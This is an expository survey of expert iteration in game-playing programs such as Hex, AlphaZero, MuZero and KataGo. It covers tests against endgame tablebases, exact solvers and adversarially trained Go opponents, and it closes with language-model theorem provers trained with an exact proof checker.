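Game programs violate nearly every assumption in these proofs. Their networks fit the data imperfectly, their searches skip most continuations, and their training games reach a tiny fraction of the possible positions. Many programs still improve for a long time. Because the rules determine the winner of each game, researchers can change one part of the loop and measure the effect against true outcomes.

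### The Hex experiments

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite edges. Anthony and colleagues ran all their 2017 experiments on a 9×9 board. They first tested distillation alone, with a fixed expert. A network learned to imitate a plain tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move, training first on 100,000 positions and then on 300,000 more from its own games. The trained network, which used no lookahead, won 87 of 162 games against that search.

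Adding this network to the search produced a new expert that won 97% of its games against the plain search, but took about twice as long per move. Giving the plain search twice as many simulations produced a win rate of only 56%, so the extra time accounts for little of the gain.

The main comparison was between expert iteration and REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method that uses no search and makes the moves of won games more likely and those of lost games less likely. Both methods started from the imitation network and used the same architecture, without value networks. One version of expert iteration collected 243,000 new expert moves in each of three rounds and discarded the old ones. Two online versions updated the network more often. The first added 24,300 moves per round and trained on the latest 243,000, while the second kept all its data, which grew by 10% per round.

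On average over five runs, expert iteration learned stronger policies than REINFORCE and learned them faster. It improved in every round, with little variation between runs. The online versions did much better than the three-round version, and keeping all the data seemed slightly better than keeping only the latest moves. Anthony and colleagues attribute the stability to the search, which covers several replies to each move, so its plans aren't tailored to the current opponent. They measured training time in network evaluations, which leaves out the time spent on the search's random rollouts, so the advantage in actual computing time may have been different.

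The team tested the value network in a longer experiment. Once the program had collected about 550,000 positions, they added value estimates to one run and continued it for another 7.4 million expert moves. A second run continued for the same time without value estimates. The run with value estimates produced clearly stronger experts, and its apprentices soon became stronger too. In both runs, later apprentices comfortably beat experts from earlier in training, which shows that improving the expert mattered.

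The final program played MoHex 1.0, a Hex program with handwritten rules for pruning bad moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 75.3% of games against MoHex with the same number and 59.3% against MoHex with 100,000. It won 55.6% against a version that had four seconds per move, more than six times as long as the learned program took. If that match had 162 games, like the one against 100,000 simulations, the score was 90 to 72, which two equal players could produce by chance. An early version of the paper mistakenly named the opponent as MoHex 2.0, which is about 250 Elo stronger than MoHex 1.0 on an 11×11 board, but the team later corrected this.

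Anthony and colleagues showed that expert iteration kept improving over the period they measured, in one game on a small board. They say their training curves do not suggest that the algorithm had converged, and their paper contains no convergence proof.

### Changing the expert

In *Policy Gradient Search*, Anthony and colleagues kept the expert iteration loop fixed and compared three search methods as the expert. The simplest chooses only the first move of each simulation adaptively and samples later moves from the apprentice, so it comes close to the one-step expert of classical policy iteration. The second is ordinary tree search. The third, policy gradient search, temporarily retrains part of the network on simulations from the current position instead of building a tree.

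Tree search trained the strongest apprentices, followed by policy gradient search and then the one-step expert. The differences grew during training because each stronger apprentice also improved the next search. The deeper experts did better even though only one-step improvement is safe to copy partially in every problem. The comparison probably understates the strength of policy gradient search, because the team had tuned its learning rate on a different network.

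They also measured how much tree search added to the apprentice at different stages of one training run. With 800 simulations per move, the advantage over the raw network was 481 Elo near the start (winning about 94% of games), 244 about halfway through (80%) and 171 at the end (73%). The shrinking gap means that the apprentice had less to learn from later experts. This would be expected if the apprentice were close to perfect play, but also if the search had come to share the network's mistakes.

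### AlphaGo Zero and the match between networks

Anthony and colleagues estimated that training AlphaGo Zero took roughly 100,000 times as much computation as the first Hex experiments, which date from the same year. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the Hex program needed no random noise at the root to keep moves in the training target, because its search tried every legal move there at least once. This takes at most 81 of 10,000 simulations on a 9×9 Hex board, but would take 361 of AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 on an empty Go board. Anthony and colleagues did not know whether noise would have helped in Hex.

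AlphaGo Zero accepted a new network only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best one. This match tests improvement directly, without requiring a proof about the search. If a round has gone wrong, whether because of a misleading search, poor imitation or bad values, the new network will usually fail the match.

However, most small improvements fail the match. A network with a true advantage of 10 Elo wins about 51.4% of its games and would pass only about 7% of the time, so small gains usually have to accumulate before a new network takes over. Such a strict rule can also block a temporary loss that leads to a later gain, as in the earlier example of a plan that the apprentice learns in parts.

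The Hex team skipped the match because it would have taken too long relative to their training time, and they found no need for it. AlphaZero dropped it as well. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes a single network that is updated continually and whose latest parameters generate the games. AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, the shogi program Elmo after less than two, and AlphaGo Lee, an earlier DeepMind Go program, after eight.

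These results show that a program can become very strong without the match. They don't show what the match contributed to AlphaGo Zero, because AlphaZero changed other things too. They also don't show that every update was an improvement.

### What search contributes to training

The expert supplies the moves that the apprentice imitates. It can also choose the moves in the training games, which determines which states the network sees, and it can help the trained program play. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated these effects in MuZero, which plans with a learned model.

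The experiments used eight tasks, including 9×9 Go, two Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and three simulated control problems. Scores are scaled so that an untrained network gets 0% and the full program gets 100%.

| Use of full tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None (training targets from one step of lookahead) | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing moves in training only | 66.7% |
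| Both uses in training | 90.3% |
| Both uses in training, and in final play | 100% |

Better targets alone raised the median by about 22 points and better training data by 20. Together they raised it by about 44, so neither could replace the other. Search in final play added less than 10 points to the median, though it was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, a control task where the program must swing a jointed arm upright. Sokoban and Go gained more from better targets, while Ms. Pac-Man gained more from better data.

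When Hamrick and colleagues limited MuZero's search to two steps during training, the apprentice still reached reasonable performance, even in Sokoban and Go. The convergence proofs can require a search dozens or hundreds of steps deep, but MuZero's value targets include several steps of real rewards, so the search doesn't have to correct the values by itself.

Careful selection of moves deep in the tree mattered only in Go. In the other tasks, a search that explored at the root and then sampled moves from the apprentice trained equally strong policies. The Go result fits the Hex comparison, where tree search beat that simpler method. In a board game, a move's value can depend on one precise reply, which sampling from the apprentice may rarely produce.

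More simulations during training generally improved performance, but too many made it worse in many tasks. In final play, using 625 simulations per move also lowered the median score by 4.7 points compared with the usual setting, which was 50 in most tasks. Errors in the learned model probably explain part of this, since they accumulate over longer simulations. Replacing the model with the real simulator raised the median by only about 2 points over the usual program.

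Another test also used the real simulator but changed the search to breadth-first, which examines every action at one depth before going deeper. Sokoban has five actions, so with five simulations the program could try each action once and take the one that led to the highest value. It did far worse than the apprentice did without search. Since the transitions were exact, the learned values were at fault. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that the values are probably least accurate after actions that the apprentice rarely takes. The problem is less visible in ordinary tree search because the apprentice's probabilities keep the search away from most of those actions.

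The same weakness appeared when the program was trained on a few mazes in a simplified Ms. Pac-Man and tested on new ones. Searching with the real simulator improved the score at first, but the score stayed well below what training directly on the new mazes would achieve, and it began to fall beyond about 3,000 simulations. Even with a perfect model of the rules, search could not make up for values and policies that failed to generalise.

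### Starting from more positions

If value estimates are inaccurate in rarely visited states, training games can start from those states. AlphaZero starts every game at the opening position and randomises its choices only over the first few moves. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) modifies AlphaZero to start some games from an archive of other positions. Two versions fill the archive with positions from earlier games, while two others use positions that appeared during searches, whether or not they occurred in a game.

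Shorter games also provide more results for the same number of moves. A 60-move game gives 60 policy targets but only one result, so all its value targets depend on a single outcome. In Connect Four, the standard program completed about 147 games per training step, and the modified versions completed more than 323. In 9×9 Go, the numbers were about 75 and more than 147. Doubling the number of independent outcomes reduces the standard error of an average by about 30%.

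Trudeau and Bowling ran each method 30 times after tuning its settings. At the end of training, the modified programs won 59–64% of their Connect Four games and 64–67% of their Go games against the standard program. A third of the way through training, they had been winning 75–80% of their Go games against it. All the methods ended with similar win rates against a separate search program in Go. With different settings, the standard program could match the others' final win rate in Connect Four, but it took longer. The evidence that the modified programs learn faster is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they end with a better policy.

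The modified programs also predicted game results more accurately. For positions that arose in search, their squared error in Go was 0.165–0.179, compared with 0.244 for the standard program. In Connect Four it was 0.108–0.136, compared with 0.161. But each program was predicting its own games, and one program's games may be easier to predict than another's.

It is hard to tell which change produced the gain. The modified programs visited more distinct positions late in the game, trained on more independent results and, in most cases, worked best with less randomness in their moves. A cleaner test would double the number of games without changing where they start. Trudeau and Bowling compared their archive with the starting-position methods of KataGo, an open-source program based on AlphaZero. In Connect Four, the archive helped more than KataGo's methods, which helped only slightly. This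 suggests that the choice of positions matters.

### Choosing the value target

True outcomes are reliable evidence about the policy that played the games, but that policy may include random exploration. Suppose a safe move wins 80% of the time, while a sharp move always wins if the player finds the right follow-up and always loses otherwise. If exploration causes the player to miss the follow-up in 25% of games, the sharp move wins only 75% of the time, and a network trained on these results will prefer the safe move. More games will make both estimates more precise but won't change this preference. It will persist unless the search looks far enough ahead to see the follow-up.

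One alternative is a greedy backup, which values a position by the best continuation in the search tree. Here it would give the sharp move a value of 1 if the search had examined the follow-up and valued it correctly. *Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero* (Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers, 2021) compared several value targets. In a small problem with a stored value for every state, training reached the optimal policy with the greedy target but not with AlphaZero's original target. This is direct evidence that training on true outcomes doesn't guarantee convergence to the optimum when exploration affects the games.

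The greedy target and two others also trained faster and performed better than the original in Connect Four and Breakthrough, a board game in which players race to move a piece across the board. A greedy backup removes the effect of exploratory blunders, but it relies on the network's values wherever the search stops before the end of the game, so it loses some of the correction that real results provide. If the network overvalues a leaf, the greedy target can carry that error directly into training.

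### Learning the rules as well

MuZero has to learn what its actions do. One part of its network turns an observation into a list of numbers, and another predicts the next list and the reward after an action. A third predicts a policy and a value from each list. Training follows a real episode for several steps and compares the predicted rewards, policies and values with the actual rewards, the search's visit fractions and a value target. This target adds the next few real rewards to the search's estimate of the rewards after them, so only part of it comes from actual play.

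This procedure does not require the predicted list to describe the next screen or board accurately. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes MuZero's success as evidence that a model can be useful without predicting images. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi. In the simpler version of this idea, a model that gives the correct value for every policy would be enough for optimal planning, even if it left out everything else.

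In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how close MuZero comes to this. They trained 30 programs on each of two control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total in the real environment.

The model's predictions for the program's own policy were almost exact over a few steps, but the errors grew with each additional step, even within the 5 or 10 steps over which the model had trained. The errors were also larger for action sequences that the program was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were especially bad at evaluating the better policies that the same program learned later. A model with this weakness gives the search little help in finding better policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly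 because the test covered only five steps.

To see how this affects planning, He and colleagues replaced the value network with random rollouts inside the model. They ran the search once with the apprentice's move probabilities and once with equal probabilities. With equal probabilities, search in the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout and did much worse than search with the true rules in Cart Pole. With the apprentice's probabilities, search in the learned model beat the apprentice alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than search with the true rules did. In Breakout, it never beat the apprentice.

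These searches lacked MuZero's value network, so they test the model alone, not the whole program. The complete MuZero played substantially better with search than without it throughout training. He et al. suggest that much of the model's benefit may come from giving the network a richer way to represent values and policies, and less of it from planning.

The experiments also showed that the apprentice's guidance mattered in Cart Pole because it kept the search closer to familiar actions, making the model's predictions along the simulated paths more accurate. *Dual Policy Iteration* similarly limits policy change so that the expert stays near the states on which the model trained. MuZero has no fixed limit, so with enough simulations, its search can still reach states where its model is wrong.

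The apprentice's guidance protects the search from errors in unfamiliar states, but it also makes the search less likely to find a good move there and collect the data that would correct those errors. Uniform exploration fits the assumptions of the convergence proofs better, but in these experiments a uniform search was often useless. A practical program has to widen its coverage gradually, while its values and model are still accurate enough to guide it.

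### What Elo ratings can show

Most of these experiments measure progress in Elo. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected score is

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A rating advantage of 70 points corresponds to a score of about 60%. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change any prediction, so a rating of 5,000 does not measure how much improvement remains.

Even a steady rise in rating can be misleading if each version plays only its predecessor. Suppose a program cycles through three styles, each of which beats the previous one 60% of the time. Its apparent rating rises by 70 points per round, or 2,100 points in 30 rounds, although it keeps returning to the same three styles. A tournament between all versions would rate the three styles equally. *Policy Gradient Search* used such tournaments to rate its networks, so cycling is unlikely to explain its curves.

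Tournaments within one training run can still miss weaknesses that all the versions share. Hernandez, Baier and Kaisers (2022), in *BRExIt*, found a related problem among Connect Four programs trained by self-play without search. A program saved after 600,000 games consistently beat one saved after 200,000 in direct matches, but did worse against tree search. The search needed 79 simulations per move to win 80% of its games against the later program, and 95 against the earlier one. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the earlier program's more random play disrupted shallow plans.

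Matches against independently designed programs, such as MoHex, are better evidence of general strength than matches against earlier versions. But testing against any fixed set of opponents can miss serious faults. A mistake that turns one win in 10,000 games into a loss lowers a program's rating by less than 0.1 Elo, yet an opponent who can bring about the position where the mistake occurs could win every game. Researchers have beaten strong Go programs by exploiting faults of this kind.

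Match results can sometimes prove that a program is not perfect. Hex has no draws, so after any opening move one side has a winning strategy. If a match includes each opening equally often with each colour, a perfect player has the winning side in half the games and wins at least those. The program trained with the one-step expert won 108 of 648 games in such a match against MoHex 2.0, so it lost at least 216 of the 324 games in which it had a winning position after the first move.

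The program trained with policy gradient search beat MoHex 2.0 by 375 games to 273. That score doesn't establish that it played perfectly, since an imperfect player could achieve the same result if its opponent made more mistakes. The apprentice from the end of this training run was certainly imperfect. It was rated 171 points below its own tree search, which implies that it won only about 27% of the games between them, while a perfect player would have won at least half. Its ratings were still rising when training ended.

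## Trained game programs tested against exact solutions and adversaries

Researchers can compare a trained program's moves with perfect play in games or endgames small enough to solve completely. They can also train a new opponent specifically to beat the program. Both tests can reveal faults that don't show up in its ratings against other programs.

### Nim and other solvable games

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of stones from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The winner depends on how many ones are in each column when the heap sizes are written in binary. If every count is even, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win by making a move that leaves every count even. For example, heaps of 1, 2 and 3 (01, 10 and 11) are lost for the player to move, because each column contains two ones.

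Parity, whether a count is odd or even, is hard for neural networks to learn from examples. Changing a single digit can change the answer, so seeing most of the heaps in Nim may reveal nothing about who is winning, whereas seeing part of a Go board usually gives some indication.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps, using 50 to 100 simulations per move. By the end of training, the value network identified the winner in about 90% of five-heap positions and more than 60% of six-heap positions. With seven heaps, it was right about half the time, no better than guessing, and the policy network chose moves only slightly better than a random one. Yet the training losses fell, and the program's rating against its own earlier versions rose. With seven heaps, the rating levelled off only after about 420 rounds.

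More search sometimes corrected the network. In one six-heap position, the network gave several losing moves higher probability than the only winning move, but the winning move received 54% of the visits after 65,536 simulations and 99% after 4.2 million. In a five-heap position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the network gave 97.4% probability to taking eight stones from the largest heap, which loses. The search had tried the winning move, taking seven stones from that heap, once after 65,536 simulations and about nine times after 4.2 million.

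At the seven-heap opening, a search of the same size gave two of the three winning moves only about 1% of the visits each. Zhou and Riis list the third as taking seven from the heap of nine, but that move loses; the winning move from that heap is to take three. They tested large searches only on selected positions, so these cases show that search can fail but not how often it does.

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compares an AlphaZero-style program with exact solvers for Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns picking a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below and to the right of it. The player who has to take the top-left square loses. The program played perfectly in sample games on the 9×9 and 10×10 boards, where the winning strategy is simple. It also played 60 games on each of two rectangular boards, choosing a best move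 61% of the time on 9×10 and 47% of the time on 10×11, and it made at least one mistake in every game.

In Connect Four, the program matched the solver on 79% of moves and again never played a perfect game. The 79% figure probably understates how well it played, because the solver prefers faster wins and the comparison appears to count slower wins as mistakes.

### Chess and Go endgames

Chess is too large to solve, but databases called endgame tablebases record the result of perfect play for every position with seven pieces or fewer. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used them to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They tested every position with three or four pieces in which a wrong move could change the result, and counted a move as a mistake only if it did, so a slower win was still correct.

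Their counts give the following error rates over 20.6 million four-piece positions:

| Network | No search | 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

With the strong network, search removed 98.5% of the mistakes, including all of those in the three-piece endgames, and left 714. The hardest four-piece endgame had one pawn on each side. In its winning positions, the error rate fell from 0.44% without search to 0.010% with 400 simulations, 0.0033% with 800 and 0.0015% with 1,600.

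In one position, the program needed about 12,000 simulations to find a winning move. In another, the raw network ranked a winning pawn move first, but searches of up to 1,600 simulations chose a king move that only draws, because the value network rated it more highly. The search chose the pawn move from about 2,700 simulations onward.

In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), AlphaZero with search quickly learned to draw against a perfect opponent in a game that is a draw under perfect play, but it did considerably worse when it played directly from its policy network.

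Leela's success in small endgames doesn't extend to all of chess. Haque's 2021 master's thesis, which has the same title as the later paper, extended the tests to five pieces. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) reports that some of the difficult five-piece endgames were far too hard for even the strongest network with deep search. In *Chess AI* (2021), Leela missed a forced checkmate in a composed puzzle after examining 60 million positions, 92.5% of which followed a single wrong move.

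Husna and Müller ran a comparable test in Go, using endgame puzzles that an exact solver can solve. On 22 difficult problems, a strong KataGo network chose a winning move 58% of the time without search and 74% with 100 visits, or simulations, per move. As they then increased the search in steps to 102,400 visits, the success rate rose at first but later declined. With so few problems, the exact trend is uncertain, but larger searches clearly did not solve them all.

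In one problem, KataGo missed the only winning move even with more than 200,000 visits and never gave any move as much as a 40% chance of winning. In another, it found a winning move with a moderate search but switched to a losing one when it searched further, because its values for the two moves were nearly equal. Husna and Müller also started matches from a set of easier positions that KataGo should have won. With 500 visits per move, it kept the win against the solver in 90.8% of them.

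Search is most reliable when it can reach the end of the game or when the network's value estimates for intermediate positions are roughly right. It helps much less when those estimates don't separate winning positions from losing ones.

### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

No solver can evaluate a full game of Go, but an opponent can show that a program is far from perfect by repeatedly beating it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such opponents, called adversaries, against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. An adversary trains much like AlphaZero but learns only from its own moves in games against KataGo. During search, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It can query that network on any position but has no access to its parameters.

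The first adversary exploited a technicality in the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could not affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A second adversary exploits a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. This adversary leads KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually predicts a win with more than 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

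Wang and colleagues' cyclic adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits per move, which can take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

Human amateurs can beat the adversary, so it doesn't win by being good at Go. It also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs it hadn't trained against. An expert Go player on the team learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games. Without computer assistance, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

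### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions where the cyclic attack had already begun. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training against the defended network it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. The second defence alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the improved KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained the transformer only on its own games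 and estimate that, with a large search, it reaches the level of the best human players.

Each defence failed against at least one newly trained opponent:

| Defence | New opponent | Defender's visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
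| Nine rounds of training | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack is the only one in the table that doesn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating board positions forbids the recapture. The attack is less effective when KataGo searches more. More search also weakened the cyclic attack on the December 2023 network, reducing the attack's success rate from 65% to 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, an account of the experiments by the research organisation FAR.AI.

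The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the adversaries it had already faced. The separately trained adversary needed less than 5% of the defender's training computation to win most games at 512 visits, but it made little progress against larger searches. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack took little computation compared with finding new ones, and they suggest that training against many more kinds of attack might eventually work.

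### Why the errors survive exact outcomes

The rules determined the results of the training games, so wrong results can't explain these failures. The simplest alternative explanation is that self-play rarely reaches the positions where the programs fail, which would violate the exploration condition in the convergence proofs. KataGo's first defence supports this explanation, since fewer than one training game in a thousand was enough to stop the original adversary.

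Haque and colleagues also found that Leela's raw network made more mistakes in positions whose distance from checkmate was less common. They counted positions in the tablebases, though, and did not measure how often each kind appeared in training.

Rarity can't be the whole explanation. In the nine-round defence, 18% of KataGo's training games in each round were against a cyclic adversary, yet the final network lost to new versions of the same attack. The differences between these versions are subtle to humans, and none is much harder to defend against than the others. The network had learned to handle the rings in its training games, but it hadn't learned a rule that covered other rings.

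Zhou and Riis put more of the blame on the network. They repeated the five-heap Nim experiment with lookup tables, which store a separate policy and value for each position and so don't need to generalise. The tables chose a correct move in about 80% of positions, roughly twice the network's rate, while their value estimates were about as accurate as the network's. This is good evidence that the network limited the policy. But the tables' accuracy rose as training visited more positions, so coverage mattered too.

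Zhou and Riis also changed the rules so that each player could take stones only from certain heaps. The best strategy is then to take one stone at a time, and the same kind of network learned it within ten rounds. This result rules out a basic fault in the program, but the new game is so much easier that the result provides little evidence about parity in particular.

Kong and colleagues kept the same network and search but added the solver's best moves to the training targets. The program then played without a mistake in all 60 test games on the 10×11 Chomp board and in 34 of 60 on the 9×10 board. The network was therefore capable of much better play than it had learned from self-play. In Connect Four, the added labels raised agreement with the solver only from 79% to 85%, so better targets weren't enough there.

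Convolution is not the sole cause of the cyclic weakness in Go programs, since a vision transformer has it too. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. An earlier test, described in the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, gave a convolutional network larger patches, but the weakness remained. That network had trained on old KataGo games, however, so it could have learned the weakness from them. The transformer trained on games it generated itself, and it still lost to the original cyclic adversary 2.5% of the time before anyone trained an attack against it. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

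Another possibility is that both sides in self-play share the same mistaken values. If the network wrongly rates a ring as safe, its owner doesn't defend it and the opponent doesn't attack it, so the game can end without revealing the mistake. The attacker undervalues the capture, and self-play is poor at correcting undervalued lines. An adversary with a separate network doesn't share the mistake and can learn to test it.

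In the games added for KataGo's first defence, one network still played both sides, yet it learned to stop the original attack. Sharing value estimates between the two sides therefore doesn't prevent the network from correcting a mistake once the position is on the board. It probably does most of its harm earlier, by making such positions unlikely to arise. None of these experiments isolates that effect, because training against an adversary changes both the opponent and the positions that occur.

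A combination of these causes best explains the Go results. Self-play rarely produces the dangerous rings, partly because both sides misjudge them. When developers add examples, the network generalises too narrowly from them.

### Rare positions and average strength

One defense of these programs is that such positions hardly ever occur. Players, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited its weaknesses before their work. KataGo still beats human professionals in ordinary games. Leela with 400 simulations makes a mistake in only about one of every 29,000 four-piece positions in the tablebase test.

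Zhou and Riis call a program a *champion* if it gets the best possible result against any opponent from the usual starting position, and an *expert* if it chooses a best move in every legal position. In Nim with one heap of two stones and 100 heaps of one, the first player wins by taking the heap of two, because this leaves 100 single stones with the opponent to move. Every later move takes one stone, so a program can become a champion by learning only the opening move. To be an expert, it would have to know whether to take one stone or two from the larger heap for any number of single stones, which requires computing the parity of that number.

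The Chomp program trained with solver labels made no mistakes in 60 games on the 10×11 board, but it chose a best move in only 29 of 35 randomly generated positions.

KataGo probably isn't even a champion by this definition, because the cyclic adversary starts from an ordinary opening and wins by inducing blunders that a human would avoid. Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo falls far short of that standard, since it loses most of its games against a program that amateurs can beat.

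The reply that such failures are rare therefore supports convergence only in the weak sense that training raises average results against ordinary opponents, and that those results may level off at a superhuman standard. Anyone who makes this reply gives up the claim that the policy approaches the optimum. The reply also doesn't support strict policy improvement, since a program can improve in common positions while getting worse in rare ones.

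KataGo's average strength is a reasonable guide for someone using it to study ordinary games, but it doesn't reliably predict how the program will do against someone who has learned how to make it lose.

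## Language-model experiments with an exact checker

In self-play, the opponent is always as strong as the program, so even a weak network gets examples of both winning and losing play. A language model working on a fixed set of problems has no such opponent, so if a problem is too hard, the checker rejects every attempt and the model gets no example to imitate. Self-play also generates harder positions as the players improve, while a problem set stays the same unless someone adds to it. The language model's expert is usually weaker too, since it often just samples many answers and filters them.

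An exact checker never accepts an answer that breaks its rule, so these experiments avoid the false acceptances that a learned scorer can make. Most still show large early gains followed by smaller ones.

### Proof search with retraining

Polu and colleagues argued that the main benefit of self-play is a supply of problems of suitable difficulty, and that a varied collection of formal statements, which need not come with proofs, could take its place. Their 774-million-parameter model proposed tactics, the commands that carry out steps of a Lean proof. In each round, they searched once for a proof of each of about 25,000 theorems from mathlib, Lean's main library, and trained the model on the proofs found so far. Each search expanded up to 512 proof states and sampled eight tactics at each.

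Over eight rounds, the success rate of a single search on held-out library theorems rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. The gain was roughly proportional to the logarithm of the round number. If that trend had continued, another 6.3 points would have taken about 72 more rounds.

The team also ran the loop without retraining, so the original model kept searching. Even after they adjusted for the computation used in retraining, this version's total of solved theorems grew more slowly. The contrast was sharpest on 5,600 artificial inequalities, built by combining known ones to a depth of up to six. The model had been trained on proofs of 100 easy examples. It proved six of the 800 inequalities at the greatest depth with retraining and none without it.

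*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, got a much larger supply of problems. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. For each statement, an AlphaZero-like search chose at random whether to attempt a proof or a disproof, and the network trained on the successful proofs and disproofs. A false statement can therefore supply training data, though it would be useless to a program that only looks for proofs.

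For very hard problems, AlphaProof repeats this training on a smaller scale. It generates variants of the target problem, such as simplifications and generalisations, and trains on them before attempting the target again. The table shows the share of problems solved on two benchmarks, one of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems and one of problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

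| Method | Computation per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 minutes on one chip | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 hours on one chip | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 chip-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 chip-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Training on variants solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 Olympiad, taking two to three days on each. The table doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning, because even the smaller training budget was 100 times the budget for the longer search.

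### Gains from round to round

*OptProver* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) shows the usual pattern of a large first gain followed by smaller ones. It adapted a seven-billion-parameter prover that was good at olympiad problems to optimization theory. Training the prover directly on formalised textbook proofs made it worse on a test of 400 optimization theorems. The textbook steps were valid, but their style differed from the model's own, and the model learned to propose similar steps that made no progress towards a proof.

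Expert iteration avoided this by having the model search for its own proofs of library theorems, textbook results and about 7,000 translated problems. After two rounds, the success rate on the optimization test rose from 13.25% to 28.75% with one attempt and from 32% to 50% with 32 attempts. Most of the improvement came in the first round. Li and colleagues suggest that this round quickly strengthened the model on easy and moderate problems, leaving the hard ones for later rounds. Since the new training problems came partly from the same field as the test, some of the gain may be due to the choice of problems rather than the loop.

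*ProofOptimizer* shortens existing proofs, so its score can improve even on theorems that already have a proof. The next table gives the average reduction in length on two sets of test proofs. The miniF2F proofs are for school-level competition problems, and the Putnam proofs are over four times as long on average. An invalid attempt counts as no reduction, and when there are 32 attempts at a proof, only the best counts.

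| Model | miniF2F, 1 attempt | miniF2F, 32 attempts | Putnam, 1 attempt | Putnam, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before expert iteration | 17.6% | 56.2% | 3.9% | 20.5% |
| Round 1 | 33.4% | 67.0% | 5.2% | 22.5% |
| Round 2 | 45.1% | 70.6% | 6.9% | 24.7% |
| Round 3 | 49.0% | 72.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% |
| Round 2, then policy-gradient training | 63.6% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 21.1% |

On miniF2F, the gain with one attempt per problem fell from 15.8 points in the first round to 3.9 in the third. On the Putnam proofs, each round added between 1.3 and 1.7 points, with no sign of slowing. Three rounds are too few to tell how far either score would have risen with more rounds.

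### Training on the prover's own mistakes

A model can also learn from failed proofs if the checker returns messages that identify the errors. On miniF2F, three kinds of compiler message account for about 52% of one prover's errors, so a repair learned on one problem may work on another. *Compile to Compress* (Li, Tian and Wang, 2026) trained provers to fix a failed proof using only the latest attempt and the compiler's messages about it.

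Their first dataset paired each prover's failed proofs with its successful ones, and the language model Claude wrote an explanation of how to get from one to the other. But a prover that has learned to repair proofs makes new mistakes, including in its repairs, that the first dataset doesn't cover. The team therefore let the trained prover keep repairing its own attempts until it succeeded or ran out of budget, then trained it on the successful sequences. Anthony and colleagues took training positions from the apprentice's own games for a similar reason.

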